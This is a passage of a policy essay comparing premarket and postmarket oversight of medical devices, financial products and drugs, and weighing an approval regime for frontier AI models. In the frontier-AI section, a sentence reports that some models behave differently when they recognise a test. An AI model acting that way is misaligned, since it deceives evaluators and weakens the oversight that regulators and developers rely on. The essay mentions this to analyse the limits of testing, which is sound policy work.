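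Because PIP was insolvent, patients sought compensation from the notified body, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000. Two German courts rejected her claim, partly because they found that a notified body's work was not meant to protect patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of notified bodies.

The EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But it had to be alert, and to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules. The court reasoned that the notified body's obligations would have no effect if its discretion had no limits. In its press release, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017), the court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that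 national law governs when patients can claim damages from them. The German court then dismissed Schmitt's claim.

French courts, which had more evidence about the audits, reached the opposite conclusion after several reversals. A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court disagreed. In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, overturned the appeal ruling (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021).

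In another case, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties. PIP made about 20,000 implants in 2004, as many as in the previous three years combined, yet it bought none of the approved gel that year. PIP hid its purchases of unapproved gel but did not falsify its records of the approved gel, and the auditors checked the purchasing department. The lower court had found that the mismatch justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud because employees hid the gel only when they heard an audit was coming. A phone call to the supplier would also have exposed it.

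In a second decision on the same day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541*, the Cour de cassation faulted auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French sister company for playing down the problems they found and recommending that the certification be kept. The court also noted that the sister company had grown closer to PIP over time.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that PIP deceived everyone, including the health authorities, and that the criminal courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud. It adds that TÜV Rheinland's job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. Much of this is true, but it does not explain why the auditors failed to notice that records they could read showed no gel purchases for a year.

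Compensation has been slow. In early 2023 an appeal court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). That May, the Cour de cassation sent the question of damages in the larger cases to a court in Lyon. One lower court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports two more rulings from 2024 that allow claims against the certifier for failing to make unannounced or targeted inspections.

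TÜV Rheinland had the legal power throughout to make unannounced visits, but did not have to use it. The 2017 regulation now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

### Plans to loosen the EU rules

Because the stricter regulation also applied to devices already on sale, notified bodies had more devices to inspect than they could certify in time. The EU therefore extended the transition to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, as Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules* explains. If older devices had lost their certificates before anyone could reassess them, hospitals might have run short of useful products with no known fault.

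On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed reforming the EU's medical device rules. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, writes that an official evaluation had concluded that the current rules caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The proposal would put some devices in lower risk classes, end the fixed five-year cycle of recertification and make notified bodies' timetables more predictable, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

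The TÜV-Verband, a trade association for German testing companies, objected in a July 2026 press release, *Medizinprodukte*, that the reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. Its members earn money from audits, so they have an interest in keeping them. But PIP's employees could hide the gel because they knew when the auditors were coming, so the cut to unannounced audits is the hardest part of the reform to defend.

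The Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons had expected adoption by summer 2026, but Trevino wrote in September that there was still time to influence the text.

### Changes the regulator accepts in advance

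Makers of AI-enabled devices may want to retrain their software several times a year. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new 510(k), so a maker could spend much of its time waiting for clearance. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to accept a *predetermined change control plan*, which the maker submits with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker intends to make, the tests each change must pass, and the risks and benefits of each. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new filing.

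Suppose a hypothetical company sells software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of adults' brains, so that radiologists can read the urgent scans first. Its plan allows the company to retrain the software on images from additional brands of scanner. Each new version must find at least 92% of bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy scans, in a fixed set of 2,000 scans that the company never uses for training.

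In March a retrained version finds 94% of bleeds and wrongly flags 8% of healthy scans. The plan allows this change, so the company records the results, updates the instructions for users and releases the new version without asking the FDA. If the version had found only 91% of bleeds, the company would have had to keep the old one.

In June the company teaches the software to detect blocked arteries too. The new version performs very well, but the change is outside the plan, because the FDA accepted tests for bleeding and has never considered what happens when the software misses a blockage. The company must file a new 510(k) and wait for clearance.

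With such a plan, the FDA decides once which changes are acceptable, and the company decides whether each update qualifies. The company also runs the tests, so the FDA depends on the company's honesty unless inspectors later check the records. The arrangement works best for a device with a narrow purpose and a measurable standard of success, which a general-purpose AI model lacks.

The EU reform would introduce similar plans, with the notified body taking the FDA's role. *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that manufacturers could make pre-agreed changes to their devices or quality systems without seeking new approval.

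American law also keeps these updates from lengthening the chain of predicates. If a rival names the bleeding detector as its predicate, the FDA compares the rival's product with the version of the detector it originally cleared, even if the company has since retrained the software.

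## Who decides that a financial product may be launched?

In most of finance, the firm that creates a product decides when to launch it. Regulators mainly require the firm to publish information, give notice or follow an internal approval process, and they can step in later if customers are losing money. The main exception in the United States is insurance, where some states must approve a price before an insurer can charge it.

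### Selling shares to the public

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a *registration statement* with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its business, finances and risks. The SEC judges whether the company has disclosed enough but does not assess whether the shares are worth buying, so a company with poor prospects can lawfully sell shares if it describes those prospects honestly.

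By default, under the U.S. Code, a company's registration statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, and sales can then begin even if nobody at the SEC has read it. But almost every company going public adds a *delaying amendment*, a short paragraph that postpones the effective date until the SEC chooses one. SEC staff send written comments, and the company revises its statement. When the staff have no more questions, the company asks them to "accelerate" the statement, or make it effective on a day that suits the company. The staff grant these requests on the commission's behalf, according to the SEC's account of the process in the Federal Register (2025).

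Companies accept the delay partly because the 20 days start again whenever they amend the statement, much as the review period for thalidomide restarted whenever Frances Kelsey found the application incomplete. They also want to set the share price just before the sale, but the automatic route normally requires them to file the price 20 days ahead.

A company that insisted on the automatic route would also risk intervention by the SEC, which can block an incomplete registration statement before it takes effect or issue a *stop order* to suspend one already in effect. A company cannot always avoid this by withdrawing its statement. In *Columbia General Investment Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a company that had repeatedly postponed its effective date in 1956 asked to withdraw its registration. Two days later the SEC refused and ordered a hearing.

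The SEC's practical control depends on its staff being at work. During the government shutdown of 2018–2019, numerous companies removed their delaying amendments and let the 20 days run, and many put them back when the SEC reopened. In the October 2025 shutdown, SEC staff made the automatic route easier by letting companies leave the final price out of the filing. Navan, which makes business-travel booking software, went public that way the same month.

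In September 2025 the SEC also ended a single commissioner's power to temporarily halt an offering. Until then, one commissioner could vote to have the full commission review a staff decision to accelerate the effective date of a registration statement, and that vote automatically suspended the decision. The SEC removed the automatic suspension because sales often begin as soon as a statement takes effect, and an interruption could cause the company to lose its financing. The full commission now decides case by case whether to suspend a decision, weighing the likelihood of inadequate disclosure against the disruption.

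### Futures contracts and self-certification

An exchange needs even less from its regulator to launch a futures contract, which fixes a price today for a sale at a later date. An airline, for example, can use one to protect itself against higher fuel prices. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees the exchanges that list these contracts.

Until 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for each new contract. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), the CFTC asked whether businesses could reasonably be expected to use the contract for hedging or for setting prices. Exchanges complained that the process was slow and expensive. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule, says that the agency never prohibited a contract for lacking an economic purpose, and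 that it approved novel contracts on catastrophe insurance and the temperature in Atlanta, among other things. The economic-purpose test may still have had an effect, because exchanges may not have filed contracts they expected to fail.

Congress replaced prior approval with *self-certification*. The exchange certifies that its contract complies with the law, including a rule against contracts that traders could easily manipulate. The CFTC must receive the certification at least one business day before trading starts. An exchange can still ask for approval, which takes up to 45 days, or 90 if the contract is novel or complex. Approval gives the exchange some assurance that the CFTC will not object later, but self-certification lets it start earning fees sooner.

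Once an exchange has certified a contract, the CFTC has few ways to stop it. The agency can suspend the listing while it pursues a case for false certification or seeks to change the contract's terms, or it can bring an enforcement action. In each case the CFTC has to find a fault in the contract, usually after one day's notice.

### Bitcoin futures

On 1 December 2017 two Chicago exchanges, CME and CFE, certified futures contracts on bitcoin. The CFTC's chairman, J. Christopher Giancarlo, called bitcoin "a commodity unlike any the Commission has dealt with in the past". But the agency did not try to block the contracts, and later explained that Congress had deliberately given exchanges the initiative (CFTC, 2018).

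The CFTC had more influence before the filing than after it. On the day of the certifications, the CFTC (2017) reported that the exchanges had agreed to "significant enhancements" after extensive discussions. The exchanges eventually required traders to deposit 47% and 44% of a contract's value, far more than for most futures. They had good reason to cooperate, since they would need the same regulator's goodwill for their next product.

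The FIA, a trade association for futures brokers, objected that one day was too short for such an unusual product and that the public should have had more chance to comment. *FIA warns on risks of cryptocurrency* (2017) reports that its chief executive, Walt Lukken, also worried about "the lack of transparency and regulation" in the underlying bitcoin markets. According to LexBlog, the FIA also complained that clearing members would bear most of the risk. These brokers and banks, which guarantee their customers' trades and share the losses if another member defaults, stood to lose money on a contract they had no say in launching.

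*CFTC to review self-certification process after Bitcoin launches* (Chender, 2018) reported that the agency would review the process, but the one-day rule is still in force. Bitcoin lost more than 80% of its value over the following year, but no clearing house failed as a result. The high deposits probably helped, and the CFTC obtained them by persuasion.

### Event contracts

Persuasion worked less well with *event contracts*, which typically pay $1 if something happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 60 cents implies that traders see about a 60% chance of the event. Exchanges that specialise in these contracts are called prediction markets.

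In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC a special power over event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. The agency can prohibit such a contract if it finds that the contract is also against the public interest. It has 90 days for the review, and it must ask the exchange to suspend trading in the meantime, but the exchange can refuse. Four cases show how this has worked:

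| Review began | Exchange | Subject of the contracts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Nadex | Elections for president and Congress | The CFTC prohibited them |
| 2020 | ErisX | American football games | ErisX withdrew them a day before the deadline |
| 2023 | Kalshi | Which party would control Congress | The CFTC prohibited them, but a court overturned the order in 2024 |
| 2025 | Nadex, by then part of Crypto.com | Sports championships | Nadex refused to suspend trading, and the CFTC took no action |

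In the Kalshi case, the CFTC argued that trading on an election amounts to gambling and therefore "involves" gaming. The judge held that only the underlying event matters, and that an election is not a game. The CFTC appealed but dropped the appeal in May 2025 after its leadership changed. As of June 2026, the new leaders had not begun any reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service.

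Exchanges now list too many event contracts for even a determined regulator to examine one at a time. They listed an average of five new ones a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025. The CFTC, which counts contracts differently, found that the daily average number listed on one of the largest markets rose from about 1,600 in April 2025 to 162,000 a year later.

In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a stricter timetable for its own reviews. To review a contract, the commissioners would have to begin within ten days of its listing, by a written decision that they could not delegate to staff. The agency would state its concerns to the exchange by day 15, and the exchange could reply by day 30 and answer the staff's recommendation by day 70. If the commission issued no prohibition within the 90 days, the contract could stay on the market. A contract that the CFTC had never reviewed could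 also stay on the market once 100 days had passed since its listing.

These steps protect exchanges from arbitrary decisions, but they also give the CFTC more ways to miss its chance to block a contract. The agency acknowledged that the public might trade contracts that are against the public interest while it reviewed them, and blamed the statute. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, criticises the proposal for treating a failure to review a contract as approval, which could make it harder for a future commission to act. That criticism has force when thousands of contracts arrive at once, because the CFTC may then let a contract through without anyone having looked at it.

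The CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts on 4 December (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, writes that the rule adopts the Kalshi judge's focus on the underlying event and requires a separate public-interest finding before the CFTC can prohibit a contract. On 3 December, the agency proposed limits on advertising to ordinary customers, including a ban on "risk-free" bonuses.

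Many states regard sports contracts as unlicensed gambling and have tried to use their own laws to stop them. The CFTC says it alone has authority over the contracts. A federal appeals court sided with Kalshi in April 2026, but by November three appeals courts had split on the question, according to Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. In late October the CFTC sued Utah to protect Kalshi from the state's gambling laws, and a day later Utah charged the company and its two founders with felonies, so an exchange can satisfy its federal regulator and still face prosecution by a state. New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to settle who has authority over the contracts, and *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that 39 states support its request.

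### Insurance prices and policies

American states regulate insurance, and they use several rules for new prices ("rates") and policy wording ("forms"). A state may apply one rule to car insurance and another to health insurance.

| Rule | When the insurer may use the new rate or form | If the state does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the state approves it | The insurer waits, unless the law treats silence as approval after a set time |
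| File-and-use | After filing it, in some states after a waiting period | The insurer goes ahead |
| Use-and-file | At once, filing it soon afterwards | The insurer carries on |

California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires prior approval for home and car insurance rates. An application counts as approved 60 days after public notice unless the insurance commissioner acts, for instance by calling a hearing. Insurers routinely waive this deadline when the commissioner's department asks, because a hearing would take longer. As with the delaying amendment, the company gives up a favourable default to avoid a dispute with its regulator.

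In May 2023 State Farm, California's largest home insurer, stopped accepting new applications. It cited building costs, the growing risk of catastrophes and the price of reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Many in the industry also blamed the approval system for keeping rates below those costs. Price controls can protect existing customers but leave new ones unable to buy a policy.

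Florida's use-and-file law lets an insurer start charging some new rates and file them within 30 days, but the state can order the insurer to refund any part that it finds excessive. This works fairly well for prices because the state can calculate the overcharge. A refund is less useful to someone who has already gone without treatment because of a badly worded health policy, which is a reason to review wording more strictly than prices.

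### Approval inside the firm

European law mostly lets a firm decide whether to launch an investment product, but sets rules for how it decides. Lawyers call these rules *product governance*. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services since 2018, a firm that designs an investment must have a formal process for approving it before anyone sells it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in the UK, has similar rules.

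Suppose a bank wants to sell a five-year bond whose payout depends on a stock market index. If the index halves, the customer loses half the money. The bank must first define a *target market*, meaning the customers whose needs the bond suits. It might choose experienced investors who can afford the loss and don't need the money for five years, and exclude people saving for a house deposit.

The bank then tests how the bond would perform in bad conditions, such as a market crash or the bank's own financial difficulties. It checks that the fees leave customers a reasonable chance of a return, and chooses sales channels that reach the intended customers. The bank's compliance staff monitor the process, and its board must have effective control over it. After the launch, the bank reviews the bond regularly. If it finds that house-buyers are buying the bond, it may have to change how it sells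 the bond or withdraw it.

No regulator signs off on the bond. The FCA can ask for the records later and punish the bank for a poor process, which gives the bank a reason to take the process seriously. But the bank defines the target market, designs the tests and profits from a launch, and the rules do not give its compliance staff a veto. The UK rules for insurance products are stricter and forbid a launch if testing shows that the product does not meet the target market's needs.

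Banks must also consider the risk a new product poses to the bank itself. Under the European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines on internal governance, every bank should have a new-product approval policy adopted by its board. The risk and compliance departments take part in the approval, and the risk department can require a change to an existing product to go through the full process. Without that power, a product team could avoid scrutiny by presenting a new product as a minor update. The risk department's standing within the bank also seems to matter. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) found that American banks with stronger risk functions were less exposed to extreme losses.

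### Named individuals in the UK

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers, who could say that a committee had made the decision or that nobody had told them about the problem. Parliament responded with the *Senior Managers regime*, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Under it, the most senior people in a firm need a regulator's approval before they take up their posts. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, so the regulator knows in advance who is answerable for what.

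If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that part of the business, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea in 2016. The regime is therefore less strict than the American rule under which John Park was convicted, since his authority over the food warehouse was enough to make him liable.

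A failed launch led to one of the regime's few public penalties. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved the accounts of its roughly five million customers to a new computer platform. Many customers could not use their accounts properly, and the bank did not return to normal until December. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the contractor behind the platform.

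A fine of that size may not deter a well-paid executive, but damage to their career might. The regime probably has a greater effect through everyday decisions than through penalties, because a manager who may have to justify a launch years later has good reason to demand evidence and keep a record of it. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of respondents said the regime had improved individual behaviour. The respondents worked for regulated firms, so the figure shows what the industry thought of the regime but is weaker evidence of how its managers behaved.

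### Banning a product after launch

EU regulators can restrict or ban a financial product that is already on sale. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) first used this power in 2018, against two products that online brokers were selling to ordinary customers.

The first was the *binary option*, a bet on whether a price will be above or below a certain level, sometimes only minutes later. If a winning bet pays a profit of 80% of the stake and a losing bet forfeits the whole stake, a customer who is right half the time averages 0.5 × 80% − 0.5 × 100% = −10% of the stake per bet. An overall loss becomes more likely as the customer makes more bets.

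The second was the *contract for difference*, which pays the change in an asset's price without the customer owning the asset. Brokers let customers bet far more than they had deposited. At a ratio of 200 to 1, a deposit of €1,000 controls a position of €200,000, and a fall of 0.5% wipes out the deposit. National regulators found that 74–89% of retail accounts lost money on these contracts, with average losses per customer ranging from €1,600 to €29,000.

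ESMA banned the sale of binary options to retail customers from July 2018. It still allowed contracts for difference, but from August it set tighter leverage limits, from 30 to 1 for major currencies down to 2 to 1 for cryptocurrencies. Customers could no longer lose more than the money in their accounts, and each broker had to publish the percentage of its customers who lost money. The measures lasted three months, and ESMA kept renewing them until most national regulators had adopted permanent versions. The FCA estimated that its own restrictions on contracts for difference would save British customers £267–451 million a year.

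Some brokers steered customers to affiliates outside the EU or encouraged them to register as professionals, who had less protection. The United States, by contrast, allows many event contracts with the same all-or-nothing payout as the banned binary options. But a binary options broker typically took the other side of the bet and gained when its customer lost, whereas an exchange matches traders with each other and earns fees.

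ESMA acted only after brokers had been selling these products for years, and the studies behind its decision measured money customers had already lost. EU law also lets regulators ban a financial product as a precaution before anyone sells it, but they have to justify the ban without data on customers' losses.

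## Why do the three regimes differ, and what carries over to frontier models?

The rules for drugs, medical devices and financial products compare as follows.

| | Drugs | Medical devices | Financial products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default if the regulator is silent | No sale | No sale, except for the lowest-risk devices | Usually the launch goes ahead |
| Time limit | US: a target of six or ten months after a 60-day check. EU: 210 days for the scientific opinion | US: 90 days for a 510(k) | US: 20 days for a share offering, one business day for a futures contract. California: 60 days for a home or car insurance rate |
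| Who produces the evidence | The company, from laboratory work and clinical trials | The maker, often by comparison with an older device | The firm, by disclosing risks or certifying that it follows the rules |
| Who signs outside the firm | An FDA official or the European Commission | The FDA or, in the EU, a notified body | Often nobody, though SEC staff usually set the date of a share offering and some states approve insurance prices |
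| Who signs inside the firm | EU: the Qualified Person, for each batch. US: the quality control unit | EU: the manufacturer, in its declaration of conformity | Whoever the firm's own process names. In the UK, a senior manager answers for each area |
| Changes after launch | Prior approval, notice or an annual report, depending on the potential for harm | A new review if the change is significant, unless the regulator accepted it in advance | A new filing, or another run through the firm's own approval process |
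| Recall | The FDA can withdraw approval, but companies carry out most recalls voluntarily | Regulators can order a device off the market | Regulators can suspend an offering or ban a product |

### Why the rules differ

The regimes differ partly because of their history. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many industries introduced rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, recounts that the liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress passed the 1938 drug law in response. But the main American law on share offerings also followed a disaster, the stock market crash of 1929, and it required only disclosure and a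 20-day wait, so the kind of harm evidently matters too.

Drugs face a stricter default than most financial products partly because a death can't be reversed, while an insurer that overcharges its customers can refund them. This also helps explain why device rules tighten with the danger, from elastic bandages to pacemakers. Frontier models can cause anything from minor harms, such as recommending a bad restaurant, to helping someone attack a hospital network or make a biological weapon, which could kill many people in a single incident. The ability to limit the damage also depends on whether the developer has published the weights.

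The regimes also differ in how well tests before launch predict harm. Clinical trials seem to be a fairly good guide to whether a drug is too dangerous to sell. Of 528 new drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009, only 22 (4.2%) later left the market, according to *How safe are new drugs?*. Trials are a poorer guide to particular side effects. In *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, Brennan (2017) reports that 32% of 222 new drugs approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010 had a safety event over a median of 11.7 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and the rest were boxed warnings or FDA safety announcements.

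More questions may remain when a trial relies on a surrogate endpoint. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, mostly by adding warnings, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval, so the surrogate endpoints may not be the cause.

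Dubin and colleagues estimated that a medical device had a 32.0% chance of being recalled within nine years after premarket approval and a 12.6% chance after 510(k) clearance, though the devices that went through premarket approval were more dangerous to begin with. Tests can reveal even less about a futures contract, because its risks depend on future prices and traders' behavior.

In this respect a frontier model is closer to the futures contract than to the pill. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour varies with further training, how people use it and the other systems it connects to. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Drugs can cause severe harm, but the tests for them are fairly good. The tests for financial products are poor, but money can mostly repair the harm. Frontier models can cause severe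 harm and the tests for them are poor, so neither regime fits them as it stands.

The faster harm appears, the more useful a recall can be. Among withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was four years to the first report of an adverse reaction and ten years to the first withdrawal (*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*). Patients can take a dangerous drug for years before it is withdrawn, which is a good reason to test drugs before they are sold. A customer who loses a binary option bet knows within minutes, although regulators still took years to ban the product.

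Some harm from frontier models would appear quickly, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, but an intruder who only copies files may go unnoticed for months. Other effects, such as changes in how users develop psychologically, may take years to appear. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) describes monitoring drugs after approval as the closest precedent for tracking these slower effects. Monitoring works better when someone is looking for a particular problem. In the cancer study, the FDA later took safety action on 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up trials included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. However, the FDA may have asked for those analyses because it was already worried about the drugs.

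Who bears the harm also matters. An investor can read about a company's risks and decline to buy its shares, so disclosure offers some protection. Patients can decline a drug too, but few could judge the evidence. A frontier model could also harm people who never use it. They can't decline that risk, so warning the model's customers does not protect them.

Frontier models resemble drugs, or look worse, in how severe the harm could be and who bears it. The case for copying the drug regime is weaker when it comes to testing, because a regulator that cannot recognise a dangerous model will delay safe ones for little benefit.

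### When is prior approval worth the wait?

A simple calculation shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a regulator has a deadline for reviewing each new model. Once the deadline passes without an answer, prior approval keeps the developer waiting, whereas *silence-as-consent*, the default under a notice with a waiting period, lets it launch. The two rules have the same result if the regulator answers in time, so the comparison concerns only models whose review is unfinished at the deadline. For such a model, let:

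- *p* be the chance that its release is severely harmful
- *H* be the cost of that harm
- *s* be the chance that a finished review catches a harmful release
- *f* be the chance that a finished review wrongly blocks a safe release
- *D* be the cost of wrongly blocking a safe release
- *W* be the cost of waiting beyond the deadline

Prior approval is better on average when:

p·s·H > (1 − p)·f·D + W

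The left side is the harm the review is expected to prevent. The right side is the expected loss from blocking a safe model plus the loss from the delay, which everyone bears whatever the result of the review.

This example uses invented values of H = $20 billion, s = 0.6, f = 0.1, D = $300 million and W = $50 million.

| | p = 1% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented, p·s·H | $120m | $60m |
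| Safe models blocked, (1 − p)·f·D | about $30m | about $30m |
| Waiting, W | $50m | $50m |
| Better rule | Prior approval, by about $40m | Silence-as-consent, by about $20m |

The two rules break even when p is about 0.67%, or one release in 150. Nobody can currently estimate p well enough to distinguish 1% from 0.5%, so reasonable people could accept every other number here and still disagree about which rule is better.

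The other numbers matter as much. If the harm were $200 billion, prior approval would be better whenever p exceeded about one in 1,500. If the review caught only one harmful model in ten, prior approval would be better only if p exceeded about 4%. A legislature that wants prior approval therefore has good reason to pay for competent reviewers first.

Critics of the FDA would put the harm from delay much higher. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the agency first approved propranolol, a beta blocker, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. It cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It also argues that officials are excessively cautious, as Janet Woodcock complained, partly because hardly anyone blames them for the people who die waiting for a useful product.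 A delay to a general-purpose model could also hold up work in many fields at once, including medicine. If D and W were ten times larger, prior approval would be better only if p were above about 6.5%.

The calculation weighs every dollar equally, although the developer and its customers bear most of the cost of waiting and outsiders bear much of the harm. It treats mass deaths as a sum of money, but a society might reasonably pay extra to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. It also treats s and f as independent, although a stricter reviewer would probably catch more dangerous models and block more safe ones.

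The two rules may also differ less in practice than in the formula. Under silence-as-consent, a regulator that needs more time can object before the deadline, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. If the developer hosts the model itself, a regulator with recall power can stop some of the harm after launch, which makes waiting less valuable. But developers who need approval may test more thoroughly before they apply, a benefit the formula leaves out.

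### The case for an approval regime

This last point comes from Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), a paper on whether approval could work for frontier models. Carpenter also led the study of drug-review deadlines. According to *Certified Safe*, which draws heavily on the paper, they reason that a regulator will probably demand more evidence than a firm would want for itself, so the firm runs more tests than it otherwise would. They also note that a drug company earns most from its newest products, so it must keep returning to the FDA for approvals and has good reason to be honest with the agency. *Certified Safe* argues that this applies at least as well to AI developers, whose best models fall behind within a year.

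A fine gives a company a weaker incentive to comply than the threat of being denied approval. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that large technology companies treat fines as a budget item, whereas a drug company cannot sell a drug until it satisfies the FDA.

*Certified Safe* bases its own scheme mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It would work roughly as follows:

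1. A company that plans to train a model above a set amount of computing applies for permission. It describes the model, predicts how the model's abilities will grow and agrees to security measures.
2. During training, the company tests the model at intervals. If its abilities run far ahead of the predictions, the regulator can pause the training.
3. Meanwhile, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release, and the company plans an experiment for each item.
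4. After training, the company runs the experiments. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of them, perhaps without revealing in advance which ones.
5. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions under which the company may deploy it. The company then reports incidents and keeps testing.

The scheme suits frontier models. Developers already work in stages, with an expensive training run followed by testing, so a regulator could add its checks without redesigning the process. Few companies can afford to train such models, so the regulator could examine each application closely. And the company knows far more about its model than anyone else, so it makes sense to require the company to produce the evidence.

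Other proposals also start oversight before a model is released. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that contact with regulators at each stage would leave fewer new risks to emerge after approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes phasing in requirements. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually perhaps need permission, as they do for rocket launches. A draft Senate bill would give the government a veto, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

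*Certified Safe* grades twelve obstacles and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval cannot succeed without much more work on them. The five are secret deployment, listing what a safe model must satisfy, proving that a model satisfies it, choosing a computing threshold that stays useful, and avoiding delays that cost the United States its lead.

The threshold problem undermines one of the scheme's selling points. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that the cost of training a model with a given level of ability would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If the threshold stays the same, equally capable models could fall below it because they need less computing power. If the regulator lowers the threshold, it would receive many more applications and could no longer study each one closely.

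The argument that companies will behave well also has exceptions. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned this when an employee disobeyed his supervisors. Boeing concealed problems while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX. *Certified Safe* suggests that Boeing had less to fear because aircraft makers seek new approvals less often than drug companies do. AI developers release models much more often, but a company that thought it was close to an extremely valuable model might decide that a single violation was worth the risk.

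### What would a regulator test?

The critics mainly object that AI models are unlike drugs. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* rejects the FDA model on this ground. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, calls the analogy "fundamentally misplaced", partly because he expects a government veto to become political and restrict speech. Supporters of a veto also have to deal with the practical differences.

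A company tests a drug for a specific use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. A frontier model has no fixed intended use, and nobody can test everything that millions of people might ask of it. But the FDA doesn't test every use either, and American doctors often prescribe approved drugs for conditions the agency never considered. *Certified Safe* proposes separate requirements for different settings, as the FAA has for different types of aircraft. A model for a developer's own trained staff would face different tests from one open to the public. A regulator could also test for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, whatever the model's intended use. That would be manageable, but it would miss any danger nobody had thought to look for.

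The lack of an accepted endpoint is harder to overcome. A heart drug trial can count deaths and heart attacks. Aircraft rules can be just as definite, such as the requirement that emergency lighting work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that people disagree much more about what an AI evaluation should measure. Carpenter and Ezell write that approval normally operates with "large samples and well-defined risks", which AI does not yet offer. They also warn that regulators may set standards assuming that future harms will resemble past ones. In July 2026, the Cato Institute complained that officials had held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI without anyone knowing what would make them safe enough to release.

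Just Security replies that regulators could begin with cybersecurity, where the tests are better because officials can check whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. A June 2026 presidential order directs the National Security Agency to develop a classified test of this kind but rules out mandatory licensing.

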